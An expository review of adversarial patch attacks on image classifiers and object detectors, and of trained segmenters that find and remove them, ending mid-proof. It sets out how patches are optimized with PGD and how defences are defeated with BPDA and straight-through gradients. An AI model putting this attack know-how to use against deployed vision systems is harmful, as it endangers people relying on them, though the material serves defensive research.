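# Finding and Removing Adversarial Patches with Trained Networks, and Attacks Aimed at the Finder

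## Adversarial patches and the idea of removing them

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimized to make a vision model fail. The model may be a classifier, which gives the whole image one label, or an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels the boxes. Earlier adversarial examples mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice, whereas a patch changes only one part of the image but can change it by any amount, so an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, VGG16 changed the label to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Researchers have since built physical attacks on the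 recognition of traffic signs, pedestrians and vehicles. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, list dozens, many in the form of clothing.

One family of defences tries to find the patch and remove it from the image before the model processes it. It is hard to determine whether this works against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence finds the patch. Two early versions, both from 2018, failed against such an attacker.

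### How an attacker makes a patch

The attack is an optimization problem. In the notation that Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) use in *Segment and Complete*, x is a clean image, l a location in it, P the patch, and A(x, l, P) the image with P pasted in at l. The model h turns that image into an output, and the loss L measures how far the output lies from the correct answer y. The attacker wants

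P̂ = arg max L(h(A(x, l, P)), y)

where the maximum runs over every patch of the permitted size whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the darkest and brightest values an image can hold. Training a network lowers this same loss by adjusting the network's weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting pixels.

The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent here, since the loss goes up). The attacker starts with an arbitrary patch, pastes it into the image, runs the model and computes the loss. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, which is the "projection". The attacker repeats this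 cycle many times. Liu and colleagues ran it 200 times in their COCO experiments with steps of 0.01, enough for a pixel to go from black to full brightness and back.

A patch made this way fits one image and one location. Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, one that works on many images. Each training step pasted the patch into a random image at a random place, rotation and scale, and the optimization raised the average log-probability of the target class across these variations. An attacker can print the resulting patch and use it without knowing anything about the scene, but Brown and colleagues note that it has to be significantly larger than a patch tailored to a single image and location. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) fooled the Inception v3 classifier with noise on 2% of the pixels, none of them over the main object. An image-specific patch is therefore a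 harder test of a defence, although a universal one is closer to what somebody could wear on a shirt.

Papers in this literature use fairly similar threat models, meaning assumptions about what the attacker can do and know. The attacker controls one region of limited size, usually a square, and can set its pixels to any values. Often the attacker also chooses the location. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the weights of every component, including the defence.

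### What a patch can do, and how far its effect reaches

An attack on a detector can have several goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, such as a pedestrian wearing the patch, and draw no box around it. A misclassification attack leaves the box but changes the label. An object-creating attack, sometimes called an appearing attack, makes the detector report something that is not there. A single patch can also combine these goals. *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) optimized a 20-by-20-pixel patch so that the detector Faster R-CNN would report the patch as a television and detect nothing else in the picture.

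Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label their toaster patch as a toaster and still recognize the rest of the image. *DPATCH* confirmed this for their patch when it tested Faster R-CNN, which examines roughly 20,000 candidate regions per image and still recognized every other object. But a patch optimized against the detector itself can also disrupt recognition of objects it does not touch, because of the network's receptive fields. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can influence it. In a deep detector, the receptive fields of the final layer span the whole image because surroundings help recognition. A blurry shape on a road, for example, is more likely to be a car than a boat. The same connections let a patch affect how the detector classifies objects elsewhere in the image.

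Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) isolated this effect in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They put a 100-by-100-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416-by-416-pixel images, covering less than 6% of the area, and kept only images in which no object of the attacked category overlapped the patch. The mean accuracy score of the detector YOLOv2 fell from 76.0 to 55.4 with a separate patch for each image, and from 76.9 to 56.2 with one universal patch per category. Neither a plain white square nor random noise in the same corner lowered the score.

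That control explains the appeal of removal. If an optimized square lowers the score by twenty points and a blank one doesn't lower it at all, then blanking the patch should restore most of the lost performance, both near the patch and far from it. Removal also doesn't require retraining the protected model (the classifier or detector behind the defence). But even in the ideal case, blanking cannot recover what the patch covers, and a blank in the wrong place deletes real content.

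### One image through the pipeline

Take a street photograph in which a pedestrian has a patch on his shirt. The first component is the localizer, which marks where in the image a patch lies. If it is a trained network that scores each pixel, it is a patch segmenter, and its output is a map of probabilities: perhaps 0.97 on the shirt, 0.03 on the pavement, something in between on a busy shop sign. A threshold, commonly 0.5, turns the map into a mask M with 1 for each pixel to remove and 0 for each pixel to keep. The simplest fill is black, which amounts to computing

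x̂ = x · (1 − M)

pixel by pixel. Other defences fill the hole with an average colour, or use inpainting, which paints in plausible content. The protected model then runs on x̂ as it would on any other picture.

The defence removes a shop sign if the localizer scores it at 0.6, but leaves a patch in place if an attacker finds a pattern that scores 0.4 and still disturbs the detector. The attacker therefore needs the same pixels to produce a low localizer score and a high loss in the protected model, and the defence is useful only to the extent that these goals conflict.

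### How researchers score attacks and defences

For classifiers, the measure is accuracy on attacked images. Detectors also need a measure of how closely a predicted box matches the true one, since a box can be nearly right. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. At the usual requirement of 0.5, that detection would count as a miss. The same ratio, taken over pixels instead of boxes, measures how well a predicted mask matches the true patch.

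Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance on one class. To compute it, one goes through all the detector's boxes for that class, from most to least confident. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, on a scale from 0 to 100, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. In the *DPATCH* experiments, Faster R-CNN started with an mAP of 75.1 on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with twenty object classes. Its AP for single classes ranged from 47.7 (plants) to 89.3 (cows). The television patch lowered the mAP to 0.98.

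A detector's mAP can fall because the detector misses real objects, or because it reports so many false ones that precision collapses even though it still finds the real ones. Saha and colleagues cared only about missed objects, so they deleted false boxes at the patch's location before computing their scores. Without such a correction, a reader cannot tell from a low mAP whether the detector missed pedestrians.

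Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim, so a lower rate is better for the defender. The aim varies from paper to paper, so success rates from different papers are rarely comparable. For photographed patches that target a particular class, Segment and Complete counted an attack as successful when the detector reported that class with confidence above 0.30 in a box whose IoU with the patch was at least 0.10. A hiding attack would need a different criterion.

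### Attackers who know the defence

It is easy to stop attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that every proposed defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, which is built after the defence is fully specified, uses knowledge of how it works, and is limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then repair their system, a new attack has to be built against the repaired version. They also noted that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, while showing that it holds would require ruling out every possible attack, and a failed attack may simply have been a poor one.

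Gradient masking is the most common way for an attack to be weak without anyone noticing. PGD needs a gradient that exists and points towards a stronger attack. The threshold in the pipeline above outputs 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it, so a tiny change in the input nearly always leaves the output unchanged, and the derivative is zero. An attack that relies on this derivative stalls, and the defence appears robust even though many damaging patches may exist. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design guarantees this effect. Randomness in the defence and very long chains of computation can also produce obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences against whole-image perturbations from one 2018 conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and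 one partially.

The same authors listed five warning signs, among them white-box attacks that do worse than attacks with no access to gradients, and attacks that fail on some images even when they can change the image without limit. Checking for these signs became routine. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, later objected that the signs do not cover every case of obfuscation, so a defence that shows none of them may still resist attacks because its gradients are useless to the attacker.

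Attackers can get around missing gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the true defence forwards, so that the loss is the real loss, and uses a smooth substitute only when computing gradients. If a preprocessing step g returns an image close to its input, as many cleaning steps do, the attacker can treat g as the identity on the backward pass and approximate the gradient of f(g(x)) by the gradient of the classifier f at the cleaned image g(x). The straight-through estimator does the same for a threshold, treating it as the identity when computing gradients. These approximations make each step slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues tried BPDA on a defence that passes every pixel value through a row of thresholds. A specially designed earlier attack had reduced that classifier's accuracy on small photographs to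 50%, and BPDA reduced it to 0% under the same limit on the size of the change.

### Two hand-made localizers and how they fell

The first patch localizers were handwritten rules. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treated the patch as a watermark stamped on the picture, and later papers call his defence Digital Watermarking. It starts from a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the predicted class. The influential pixels are scattered in ordinary photographs, but a patch produces one dense cluster of them. The defence thresholds the map, closes small holes with standard operations, drops regions below a minimum area and blacks out the remaining regions in the picture.

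In a test on 400 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, this method rescued 98% of the images on which a targeted LaVAN attack covering 2% of the area had fooled VGG-19. It rescued only 63% when the attacker accepted any wrong label and stopped at the first one, because these weaker attacks leave a fainter cluster. The method also lowered VGG-19's accuracy on clean images from 74.2% to 65.4%.

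Hayes tested an attacker who knew the method but not its settings. When the attacker still altered 2% of the pixels but scattered them over the whole image, the rescue rate fell to 4.6%. The rate was 91.2% when the altered pixels stayed within 5% of the image, and Hayes concluded that an attacker confined to a small region could not get past the defence. He also saw why a direct attack on the defended model gets stuck, and his explanation fairly describes gradient masking. As soon as the patch triggers the mask, the defence blacks out the patch, and the attacker has no further information to optimize from.

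Local Gradients Smoothing, by Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), uses a different clue and never consults the classifier. Pixel values inside a patch tend to change abruptly from one pixel to the next. The defence measures the strength of these changes everywhere (the image gradient, which has nothing to do with the gradient of the loss) and rescales it to a map g(x) between 0 and 1. It then goes over the map in overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels and sets g to zero wherever a window's average is 0.1 or less, so that quiet parts of the picture stay as they are. Finally it darkens the rest:

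T(x) = x · (1 − λ g(x))

with λg(x) capped at 1. At the setting λ = 2.3, any pixel in a retained window with g above about 0.43 turns black.

With Inception v3 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a LaVAN patch of 42 by 42 pixels reduced accuracy to 11.0% without the defence and 70.9% with it. On clean images, the defence lowered accuracy modestly, from 75.6% to 71.1%. Naseer and colleagues also ran BPDA against their own defence on 1,000 images. The attack succeeded on 18% of them, compared with 88% for no defence and 73% for JPEG compression, and they called their method by far the most resistant. They argued that smoothing suppresses the patch almost to nothing, which leaves BPDA little to exploit. But BPDA in its simplest form assumes that the cleaned image resembles the original, and this defence deliberately changes the image inside the patch, the only region that matters to the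 attacker. The low success rate may therefore be due more to a badly chosen substitute for the defence's gradient than to the strength of the defence.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, retested both defences with the original models, VGG-19 for Digital Watermarking and Inception v3 for Local Gradients Smoothing. They weakened the attacker by allowing patches only in the corners of the image. First they optimized patches against the classifier alone and roughly reproduced the published results. Then they made the attack account for the defence. For Digital Watermarking they used BPDA with the identity as the substitute. For Local Gradients Smoothing they differentiated through the formula for T(x), ignoring that the windows and the threshold have no useful derivative. The remaining accuracy on ImageNet was as follows.

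| Defence | Patch optimized against | 42×42 pixels | 52×52 pixels | 60×60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradients Smoothing | classifier alone | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | classifier and defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | classifier alone | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | classifier and defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The largest of these patches covers about 4% of the image. Any wrong label counts as a success here, whereas Naseer and colleagues counted only one particular wrong label. This looser criterion explains little of the collapse, because it applies to every row of the table, and Local Gradients Smoothing still stays at 78% under it until the attacker differentiates through the smoothing.

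Chiang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, Digital Watermarking scored lower on clean images (45.3%) than under a non-adaptive attack with a 5-by-5 patch (59.3%). The rule always removes something, so when there is no patch it removes the object. They also criticized both defences for depending heavily on hand-set thresholds, which neither paper offers a way to learn.

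Later work on detectors shows the same pattern for Local Gradients Smoothing. In the 2021 Segment and Complete experiments on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, detectors using it had an mAP of 35.2 against 100-by-100 patches made without regard to the defence, and 15.9 once the attack used BPDA. With no defence, the mAP was 14.4. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method raises the AP for people from 30.7 to 71.6, averaged over eleven detectors, but this was against universal patches optimized against the detectors alone.

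Researchers responded to the defeat in two ways. Chiang and colleagues gave up on contests between defence and attack and built a certified defence, which proves for a given image that no patch up to a fixed size can change the answer. They judged their own version unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Others kept the find-and-remove pipeline but replaced its hand-made rule with a trained network, because an attacker who knows that a defence looks for sharp edges or dense clusters of influence can design a patch that avoids them. Segment and Complete, by Liu, Levine and colleagues, trains a segmenter on the patches that fool it.

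## Training a network to find patches by attacking it

The standard way to harden a network against attackers who know its weights is adversarial training. At every training step, the trainer attacks the network in its current state and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer on the attacked images. As a formula, the weights θ of a model f solve

min_θ E[ max_p L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

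where x′ is a training image with the patch p pasted in and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximization is an ordinary patch attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training.

Training object detectors this way works poorly. When Liu and colleagues tried it on Faster R-CNN as a comparison for Segment and Complete, one epoch (one pass through the COCO training images) took 32 hours on ten graphics cards, even with attacks of only 30 steps. After ten epochs, the detector's mAP was 40.2 on clean images, compared with 49.0 without this training, and 18.6 against 100-by-100-pixel patches, compared with 14.4. They say longer training or better settings might have helped, but they lacked the computing resources to try.

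The alternative is to leave the detector mostly unchanged and train a second network, the finder, to look for patches. The methods differ mainly in whether the attacks used during training target the finder, the protected model or both at once.

### Two forerunners: a masking network and an extra class

Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, put a network called MaskNet in front of a pre-trained detector. (This is not the Chiang of the certified defence.) MaskNet is a U-Net, an architecture that shrinks the image in stages to gather context and then enlarges it back to full size, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. For each pixel it outputs a number between 0 and 1. The pipeline multiplies the image by this map, so a 0 blacks out the pixel and a 1 leaves it alone. With g for MaskNet and ξ for its weights, training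 solves

min_ξ E[ max_p L(f(x′ · g(x′; ξ); θ), y) ]

while the detector's weights θ stay fixed. Nobody tells MaskNet where the patch is. It learns to black out patches because doing so lowers the detector's loss on attacked images, and it learns to spare pedestrians because blacking them out would raise the loss. Training therefore needs the detector at every step, and labelled boxes for every image.

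The attacker in the training loop has the weights of both networks. On COCO it optimized one 80-by-80 patch per image for 10 steps, and the test attacks ran for up to 30 steps. Without a defence, the test patches lowered the mAP of the detector YOLOv3 from 52.3 to 26.1. With MaskNet, mAP fell only to 46.8 under attack and was almost unchanged on clean images, at 52.0. As a control, Chiang and colleagues used the same kind of training attack to adjust YOLOv3 itself, and that version reached 41.9.

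The control, the adjusted detector, did much worse on INRIA, a small collection of pedestrian photographs, where the attack put a patch on every person. After training with 30-step attacks, the control had an mAP of 90.1 against 10-step patches but 48.6 against 100-step patches, while the MaskNet pipeline's mAP fell only from 90.1 to 88.3. With 80 steps in training, the control's mAP still fell from 97.6 against 100-step patches to 67.2 against 200-step patches, while MaskNet's went from 86.1 to 84.2.

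A score of 97.6 under attack is odd for a detector that scores 84.0 on clean images. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to treat a patch as evidence of a person, since every person in the attacked training images wore one. They argue that MaskNet's pipeline cannot do this, because a masked patch contains only zeros. But a detector can presumably learn that a black square marks a person, too. On INRIA, they also let the detector's weights change once MaskNet had caught up, and that version scored higher with random-noise patches on the pedestrians (92.2) than without them (87.8). The version with fixed weights shows the effect of masking more clearly. It scored 83.0 on clean images, 84.7 with noise patches and 82.0 against 30-step attacks, so masking undid nearly all of the attacks' damage, but adding the network lowered the clean score by 4.4 points compared with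 the undefended detector. On COCO, where patches were placed at random, freeing the weights changed these scores by less than a point.

A learned finder can also be trained to handle smooth patches, which weaken hand-made rules that look for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Chiang and colleagues added smooth patches to the training attacks by penalizing such changes in a random share of the steps. On COCO, MaskNet then scored 46.6 against ordinary patches and 46.3 against smooth ones, while Local Gradients Smoothing, a hand-made rule, fell from 44.2 to 39.5.

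Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that placing a network in front of a detector resembles gradient masking, but reply that the attacker they use in training has that network's weights. This is a fair reply about training, but it doesn't show how good the attack was. When MaskNet blacks out a patch, the attacker can get stuck, as Hayes saw with his own defence. The COCO score was 46.8 after both 20 and 30 attack steps, which is consistent with either a reliable finder or a stalled attack.

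In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) taught the detector YOLOv2 to report patches as one more kind of object, without removing anything from the image. For every candidate box, YOLOv2 outputs four coordinates, an "objectness" score for whether the box contains anything, and one probability per class. With the twenty classes of Pascal VOC, that makes 25 numbers. Their version, Ad-YOLO, adds a patch class and outputs 26. YOLOv2 can report overlapping objects, so they hoped Ad-YOLO would label the patch and still report the person wearing it.

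Ad-YOLO's developers needed varied patches to train it. They optimized universal patches to hide pedestrians from YOLOv2, retrained the detector on images containing those patches, attacked the retrained detector, and repeated the process until they had four detectors. The patches varied greatly between detectors but looked alike when made against the same one. They attacked each detector five times and saved ten snapshots from each attack, which gave 200 patches. They trained Ad-YOLO on 160 of these and used the other 40 for testing.

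Ji and colleagues then attacked each detector with patches optimized against it. The AP for persons was 33.93 for YOLOv2, 61.65 for the best of the retrained detectors and 80.31 for Ad-YOLO. The gap of almost 19 points between the last two may come from Ad-YOLO's extra class for patches, its more varied training data, or both. The retrained detectors had trained on patches without a label for them, and Ad-YOLO was the only detector that had seen patches made against all four detectors.

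A bigger problem with the 80.31 is that the 40 test patches, which Ji and colleagues had made against other detectors, lowered Ad-YOLO's AP to 77.82. They did more damage than a patch optimized with full access to Ad-YOLO, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign that a white-box attack is too weak. The attack's objective may be the cause. It lowers objectness, which YOLOv2 computes for boxes around both patches and people. Because Ad-YOLO also detects patches, some of the optimization may have gone into hiding the patch instead of the pedestrian.

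### Segment and Complete's segmenter

Liu and colleagues separated the finder from the detector. Their patch segmenter is a small U-Net, trained in two stages, that learns from true masks instead of the detector's mistakes.

For each dataset, they began by optimizing 100-by-100 patches against Faster R-CNN in 55,000 training images. They used 50,000 of these images for training and 5,000 for validation, and the patches in them never changed afterwards. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

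L_BCE(M̂, M) = − Σ_ij [ M_ij log M̂_ij + (1 − M_ij) log(1 − M̂_ij) ]

Here M is the true mask and M̂ holds the segmenter's probabilities. A patch pixel scored at 0.97 adds about 0.03 to the loss, and one scored at 0.03 adds about 3.5. The training program replaced a random 30% of the attacked images with their clean originals, so that the segmenter would also learn to mark nothing when an image has no patch. Five epochs took about three hours on one graphics card.

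After this stage the segmenter recognizes patches of the kind that an attack on Faster R-CNN produces. An attacker who has the segmenter's weights can change the patch until it no longer resembles them. Liu and colleagues therefore added one epoch of what they call self-adversarial training. For each image x and a random location l, they optimized a new patch against the segmenter PS itself:

P̂(x, l) = arg max_P L_BCE(PS_θ(A(x, l, P)), M)

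The attack took 200 gradient steps of size 0.01. They then adjusted the segmenter's weights θ to solve

min_θ [ λ E_x L_BCE(PS_θ(x), M) + (1 − λ) E_x,l L_BCE(PS_θ(A(x, l, P̂(x, l))), M) ]

with λ = 0.3. The part weighted by λ concerns clean images, for which M is zero everywhere, and it discourages the segmenter from marking ordinary objects. Because the loss adds up errors over the whole image, the training attacker can gain in two ways. It can make the segmenter overlook the patch, or make it mark clean areas elsewhere.

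This stage can use any collection of photographs without labels, because the training program chooses where to paste the patch and that determines the correct mask. It doesn't need the protected detector either, since the formulas don't include the detector h. The 55,000 fixed patches required both labels and the detector. Each attack step takes little computation because the segmenter is much smaller than the detector, but every image needs 200 steps. The single epoch on COCO took about eight hours on ten cards. That is roughly 27 times the computation of the first stage, but a quarter of the time of an epoch of adversarial training on the detector.

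Liu and colleagues tested whether the segmenter depends on the detector by putting the same segmenter, without retraining, in front of a different detector, SSD. With the defence, SSD's mAP was 44.4 on clean images and 38.8 under attack with 100-by-100 patches.

The training attacker's task is easier than a real attacker's, because its patch has to fool the segmenter but does not have to harm any detector. One permitted patch simply repeats the pixels already in the picture. No segmenter can mark that patch correctly, because the image is identical to a clean one, whose correct mask is empty. A perfect training attacker would find this patch every time. Self-adversarial training presumably works because 200 gradient steps usually produce a patch that still looks artificial. A segmenter trained this way is probably weakest against patches that look like ordinary picture content and still disturb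 the detector.

### PatchZero: attacking the whole pipeline

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), developed at about the same time, uses a larger segmenter, PSPNet, built on a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its training set is half clean and half attacked images. The defence enlarges the mask by a few pixels, because the segmenter tends to miss the patch's edge, and then fills the masked area with the dataset's average pixel value.

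The first stage of training resembles the start of Segment and Complete. The attacker optimizes patches against the protected model alone, and the segmenter learns to mark them. The second stage starts when the segmenter begins to converge. The attacker then optimizes against the entire pipeline, from the image through the segmenter and the mask to the protected model's loss, and makes new patches at every training step using the current weights. A smooth function replaces the threshold so that gradients can pass through.

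Xu and colleagues explain why stage two cannot come first. When the attack targets the whole pipeline, much of the gradient passes through the segmenter, since a changed pixel can change the mask. An untrained segmenter produces a mask that changes arbitrarily with the input, so the gradient that reaches the patch is misleading. The attacker then produces weak patches, and a segmenter trained on them learns little about strong ones. Stage one trains the segmenter enough for its gradients to guide the attack.

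PatchZero and Segment and Complete train against different attackers. PatchZero's stage-two attacker has the same goal as a real one, because its patch has to survive the segmenter and then change the protected model's answer. Training is therefore not wasted on harmless patches. However, every attack step must also run the protected model, every image needs a label, and the segmenter specializes in patches that are dangerous to that model. Segment and Complete avoids these drawbacks, but its training attacker has a different goal from a real one.

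In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the stage-two patches at first looked like those from stage one and gradually became denser and more granular, and the segmenter learned to mark these too. It is not obvious that such a race should stabilize, because the attacker moves last and, as Xu and colleagues note, one might expect it always to win.

It is hard to say how much stage two helps against an attacker who knows about the segmenter, because Xu and colleagues report no attack on the whole pipeline with a segmenter trained only through stage one. They do report results for both segmenters under the simpler attack, which targets only the protected model, and accuracy was lower after stage two. With PGD patches covering 2% of each ImageNet photograph, it fell from 81.07% after stage one to 75.60% after stage two. With the other two attack methods, it fell by three to four points.

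### What self-adversarial training added

Segment and Complete includes the comparison that PatchZero lacks. Liu and colleagues built up the defence one component at a time and ran a new adaptive attack against each version. Each test used 1,000 images and three rounds of random patch locations. They did this on COCO and on xView, a collection of overhead images. The scores below are mAP, with patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

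| Version of the defence | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on fixed patches | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| The same, after self-adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| The same, with shape completion | 44.0 | 22.1 |
| *Undefended detector on clean images* | 49.0 | 27.2 |

Shape completion, the "Complete" of the name, enlarges a partial mask to cover every square that could be the true patch.

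On COCO, a segmenter trained only on fixed patches is almost no help against an attacker who knows the segmenter. It scores 18.7, no better than the adversarially trained detector. One epoch of self-adversarial training adds 21.8 points. The gain was similar for patches of 75 by 75 pixels (18.2) and 125 by 125 (23.5). Results varied by less than one point between rounds, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

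The experiment does not quite show that attacking the segmenter caused the improvement. The improved version also had an extra epoch of training, with a newly made patch in every image, and no other version was trained for an extra epoch on new patches optimized against the detector. Liu and colleagues considered that alternative but rejected it because it needs labels and is slower. Some of the gain could therefore come from more varied data, though it would be surprising if most of it did, since five epochs on 50,000 fixed patches had added only 4.3 points.

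The xView figures are harder to interpret. Self-adversarial training added only 4.3 points there, which is 20% of the 21.9 points the undefended detector lost to the patches. On COCO it recovered 63% of a 34.6-point loss, so the lower ceiling on xView does not explain the small gain. Liu and colleagues do not say what does, but their paper contains some clues.

One possible reason for the smaller gain on xView is that the segmenter may have had less training. An epoch of self-adversarial training took four hours on xView and eight on COCO, with the same ten cards and the same number of attack steps. If each image took about as long on both, the xView segmenter was trained on only half as many patches aimed at it. It had also recovered more of the loss in the first stage, 26% compared with 12% on COCO, so there was somewhat less left to gain.

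Another clue is that shape completion added 6.7 points on xView and 3.5 on COCO. Completion can only enlarge a mask that already covers part of the patch, so the xView segmenter must often have found the patch but missed some of it. Even a small missed area can do a lot of harm. Xu and colleagues measured this on RESISC-45, another set of overhead images. When their attack targeted the whole pipeline instead of the classifier alone, the share of patch pixels that PatchZero found dropped only from 99.8% to 98.8%, but accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 76.4%. They attributed part of the accuracy loss to uncovered pixels at the patch's border. If the same thing happened on xView, self-adversarial training may have improved the masks more than the mAP suggests. However, Liu and colleagues tuned shape completion's settings on 200 xView images under adaptive attack, which may have inflated its contribution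 there. No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

### RADAP: better training data, but no attack on the segmenter

*RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a defence for face recognition, shows what careful training can do when it includes no patches aimed at the segmenter itself. The researchers, a different group from the one behind Segment and Complete, wanted a segmenter that could handle patches of any shape, such as spectacle frames or a respirator mask.

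Their training patches are irregular blobs. The program generates random noise, suppresses its high frequencies so that only broad light and dark areas remain, and keeps the brightest 2% to 30% of the image as the patch area. It then optimizes the pixels in that area against the face recognition model for a random number of steps between 1 and 1,000, which yields both crude and highly refined patches. The segmenter, again a U-Net, trains on these patches with a cross-entropy loss that multiplies each pixel's term by e^(β∇M), where ∇M is the edge strength of the true mask at that pixel and β is 1. This weighting makes mistakes along the patch's outline count for more.

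When the attacker made blob-shaped patches and ignored the segmenter, the recognizer was 65.87% accurate on a set of 100 people if the segmenter had been trained on rectangles with ordinary cross-entropy. Adding the edge weighting raised this to 77.57%. Training on blobs gave 78.76% without the weighting and 78.86% with it, only 0.04 percentage points below the 78.90% that a perfect mask would have given.

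The same experiments also tested, separately from finding the patch, how well the recognizer copes with the hole left by masking it. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained a recognizer on faces with random blobs blacked out. With a perfect mask over spectacle-shaped patches, an ordinary recognizer was right 64.23% of the time and the one trained this way 91.42%. Segment and Complete had likewise suggested adjusting detectors to images with black blocks in them. This approach requires retraining the protected model.

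Then the attacker took the segmenter into account. The table gives the recognizer's accuracy in percent. "Split and fill" is a final step that RADAP adds to repair the mask.

| Patch shape | Segmenter, simple attack | Segmenter, adaptive attack | With split and fill, adaptive attack | Segment and Complete, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | 91.4 | 16.5 | 82.9 | 14.4 |
| Sticker | 92.6 | 71.9 | 91.2 | 88.9 |
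| Respirator mask | 87.5 | 4.6 | 81.8 | 69.8 |
| Random rectangles | 92.1 | 61.4 | 89.8 | 85.4 |
| Random blobs | 78.9 | 26.4 | 69.8 | 26.3 |

A segmenter that was nearly perfect on respirator-shaped patches became useless when the attacker targeted it. Varied shapes and sharper outlines did not protect against this, much as 50,000 fixed patches gave little protection on COCO. Segment and Complete held up better on stickers, respirators and rectangles. It failed on spectacles and blobs, but it had already failed on them under the simple attack (30.8% and 21.8%) because its square training patches and square completion do not suit those shapes.

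Split and fill may be a substitute for self-adversarial training that takes less compute, but the attacks used to test it may have been too weak. It divides the 112-by-112-pixel mask into an 8-by-8 grid, fills each cell in which the segmenter has marked more than 14 of the 196 pixels, and clears the rest. An attacker would have to suppress about 93% of the marks in a cell to stop it from being filled, which is a real obstacle. But the filling step is itself a threshold, and the RADAP paper describes a smooth substitute only for the segmenter's own cut-off at 0.5. With the filling step in place, the adaptive attack hardly did better than the simple one (for blobs, accuracy was 69.75% under the adaptive attack and 69.79% under the simple one), which may well be due to gradient masking. The attacks also changed each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than a printed patch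 can.

### Patches outside the training loop

All of these segmenters depend on the patches generated during their training, and a comparison from August 2026 shows how much this matters for Segment and Complete. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed a defence for self-driving cars that has no segmenter and trains only on clean images. The defence generates a new set of slightly different detectors from random noise for each video frame, so an attacker cannot know which ones are running. The researchers tested Segment and Complete as a baseline, in its original configuration, against patches optimized for an undefended detector.

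Square patches on pedestrians hid the person or disrupted detection in 58.7% of images without a defence and in 12.4% with Segment and Complete. For rectangular patches, the rate fell only from 68.5% to 63.5%. On stop signs, four attacks succeeded exactly as often with the defence as without it. None of these attacks was designed to fool the segmenter. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to irregular shapes and realistic textures, since Segment and Complete was trained on noisy squares. During that training, the attacker could set every pixel of the patch but could not change its outline.

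## What can be proved about completing a partial mask

Shape completion tries to recover the parts of a patch that the segmenter in Segment and Complete missed. It assumes the patch is square, so the pixels the segmenter did mark limit where the edges can be. Liu and colleagues proved that the completed mask covers the whole patch whenever the segmenter's mask is close enough to the true one. The proof is sound, but its condition depends on the segmenter's output on an attacked image, and the attacker can influence that output.

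### The guarantee

Let M again be the true mask, and let M̂ now be the segmenter's mask after thresholding. The Hamming distance d(M̂, M) is the number of pixels on which the two masks disagree. It counts patch pixels that the segmenter missed as well as clean pixels that it marked by mistake. A square patch with sides of s pixels has an area of s², so dividing by s² gives the error as a fraction of the patch's area. For a chosen tolerance γ, Liu and colleagues wanted a completed mask M̂_SC with this property:

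if d(M̂, M) / s² ≤ γ, then M̂_SC contains every pixel of M.

Suppose first that the defender knows s. The algorithm compares M̂ with every s-by-s square Q that fits in the image and keeps those with d(M̂, Q) ≤ γs². The completed mask is the union of the kept squares. If the condition holds, the true patch is one of them, so the union covers it.

No smaller mask would preserve the guarantee. Any pixel in the union lies in some kept square Q, and Q could be the true patch because M̂ differs from it by no more than the tolerance. A rule that left this pixel out would break the guarantee if Q were the true patch, and we cannot rule that out from M̂ alone.

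A little algebra makes the algorithm easier to follow. Let n_in be the number of marked pixels inside Q and n_out the number outside. If Q were the patch, the segmenter would have missed s² − n_in pixels and wrongly marked n_out. The distance is the sum of these, so the algorithm keeps Q when

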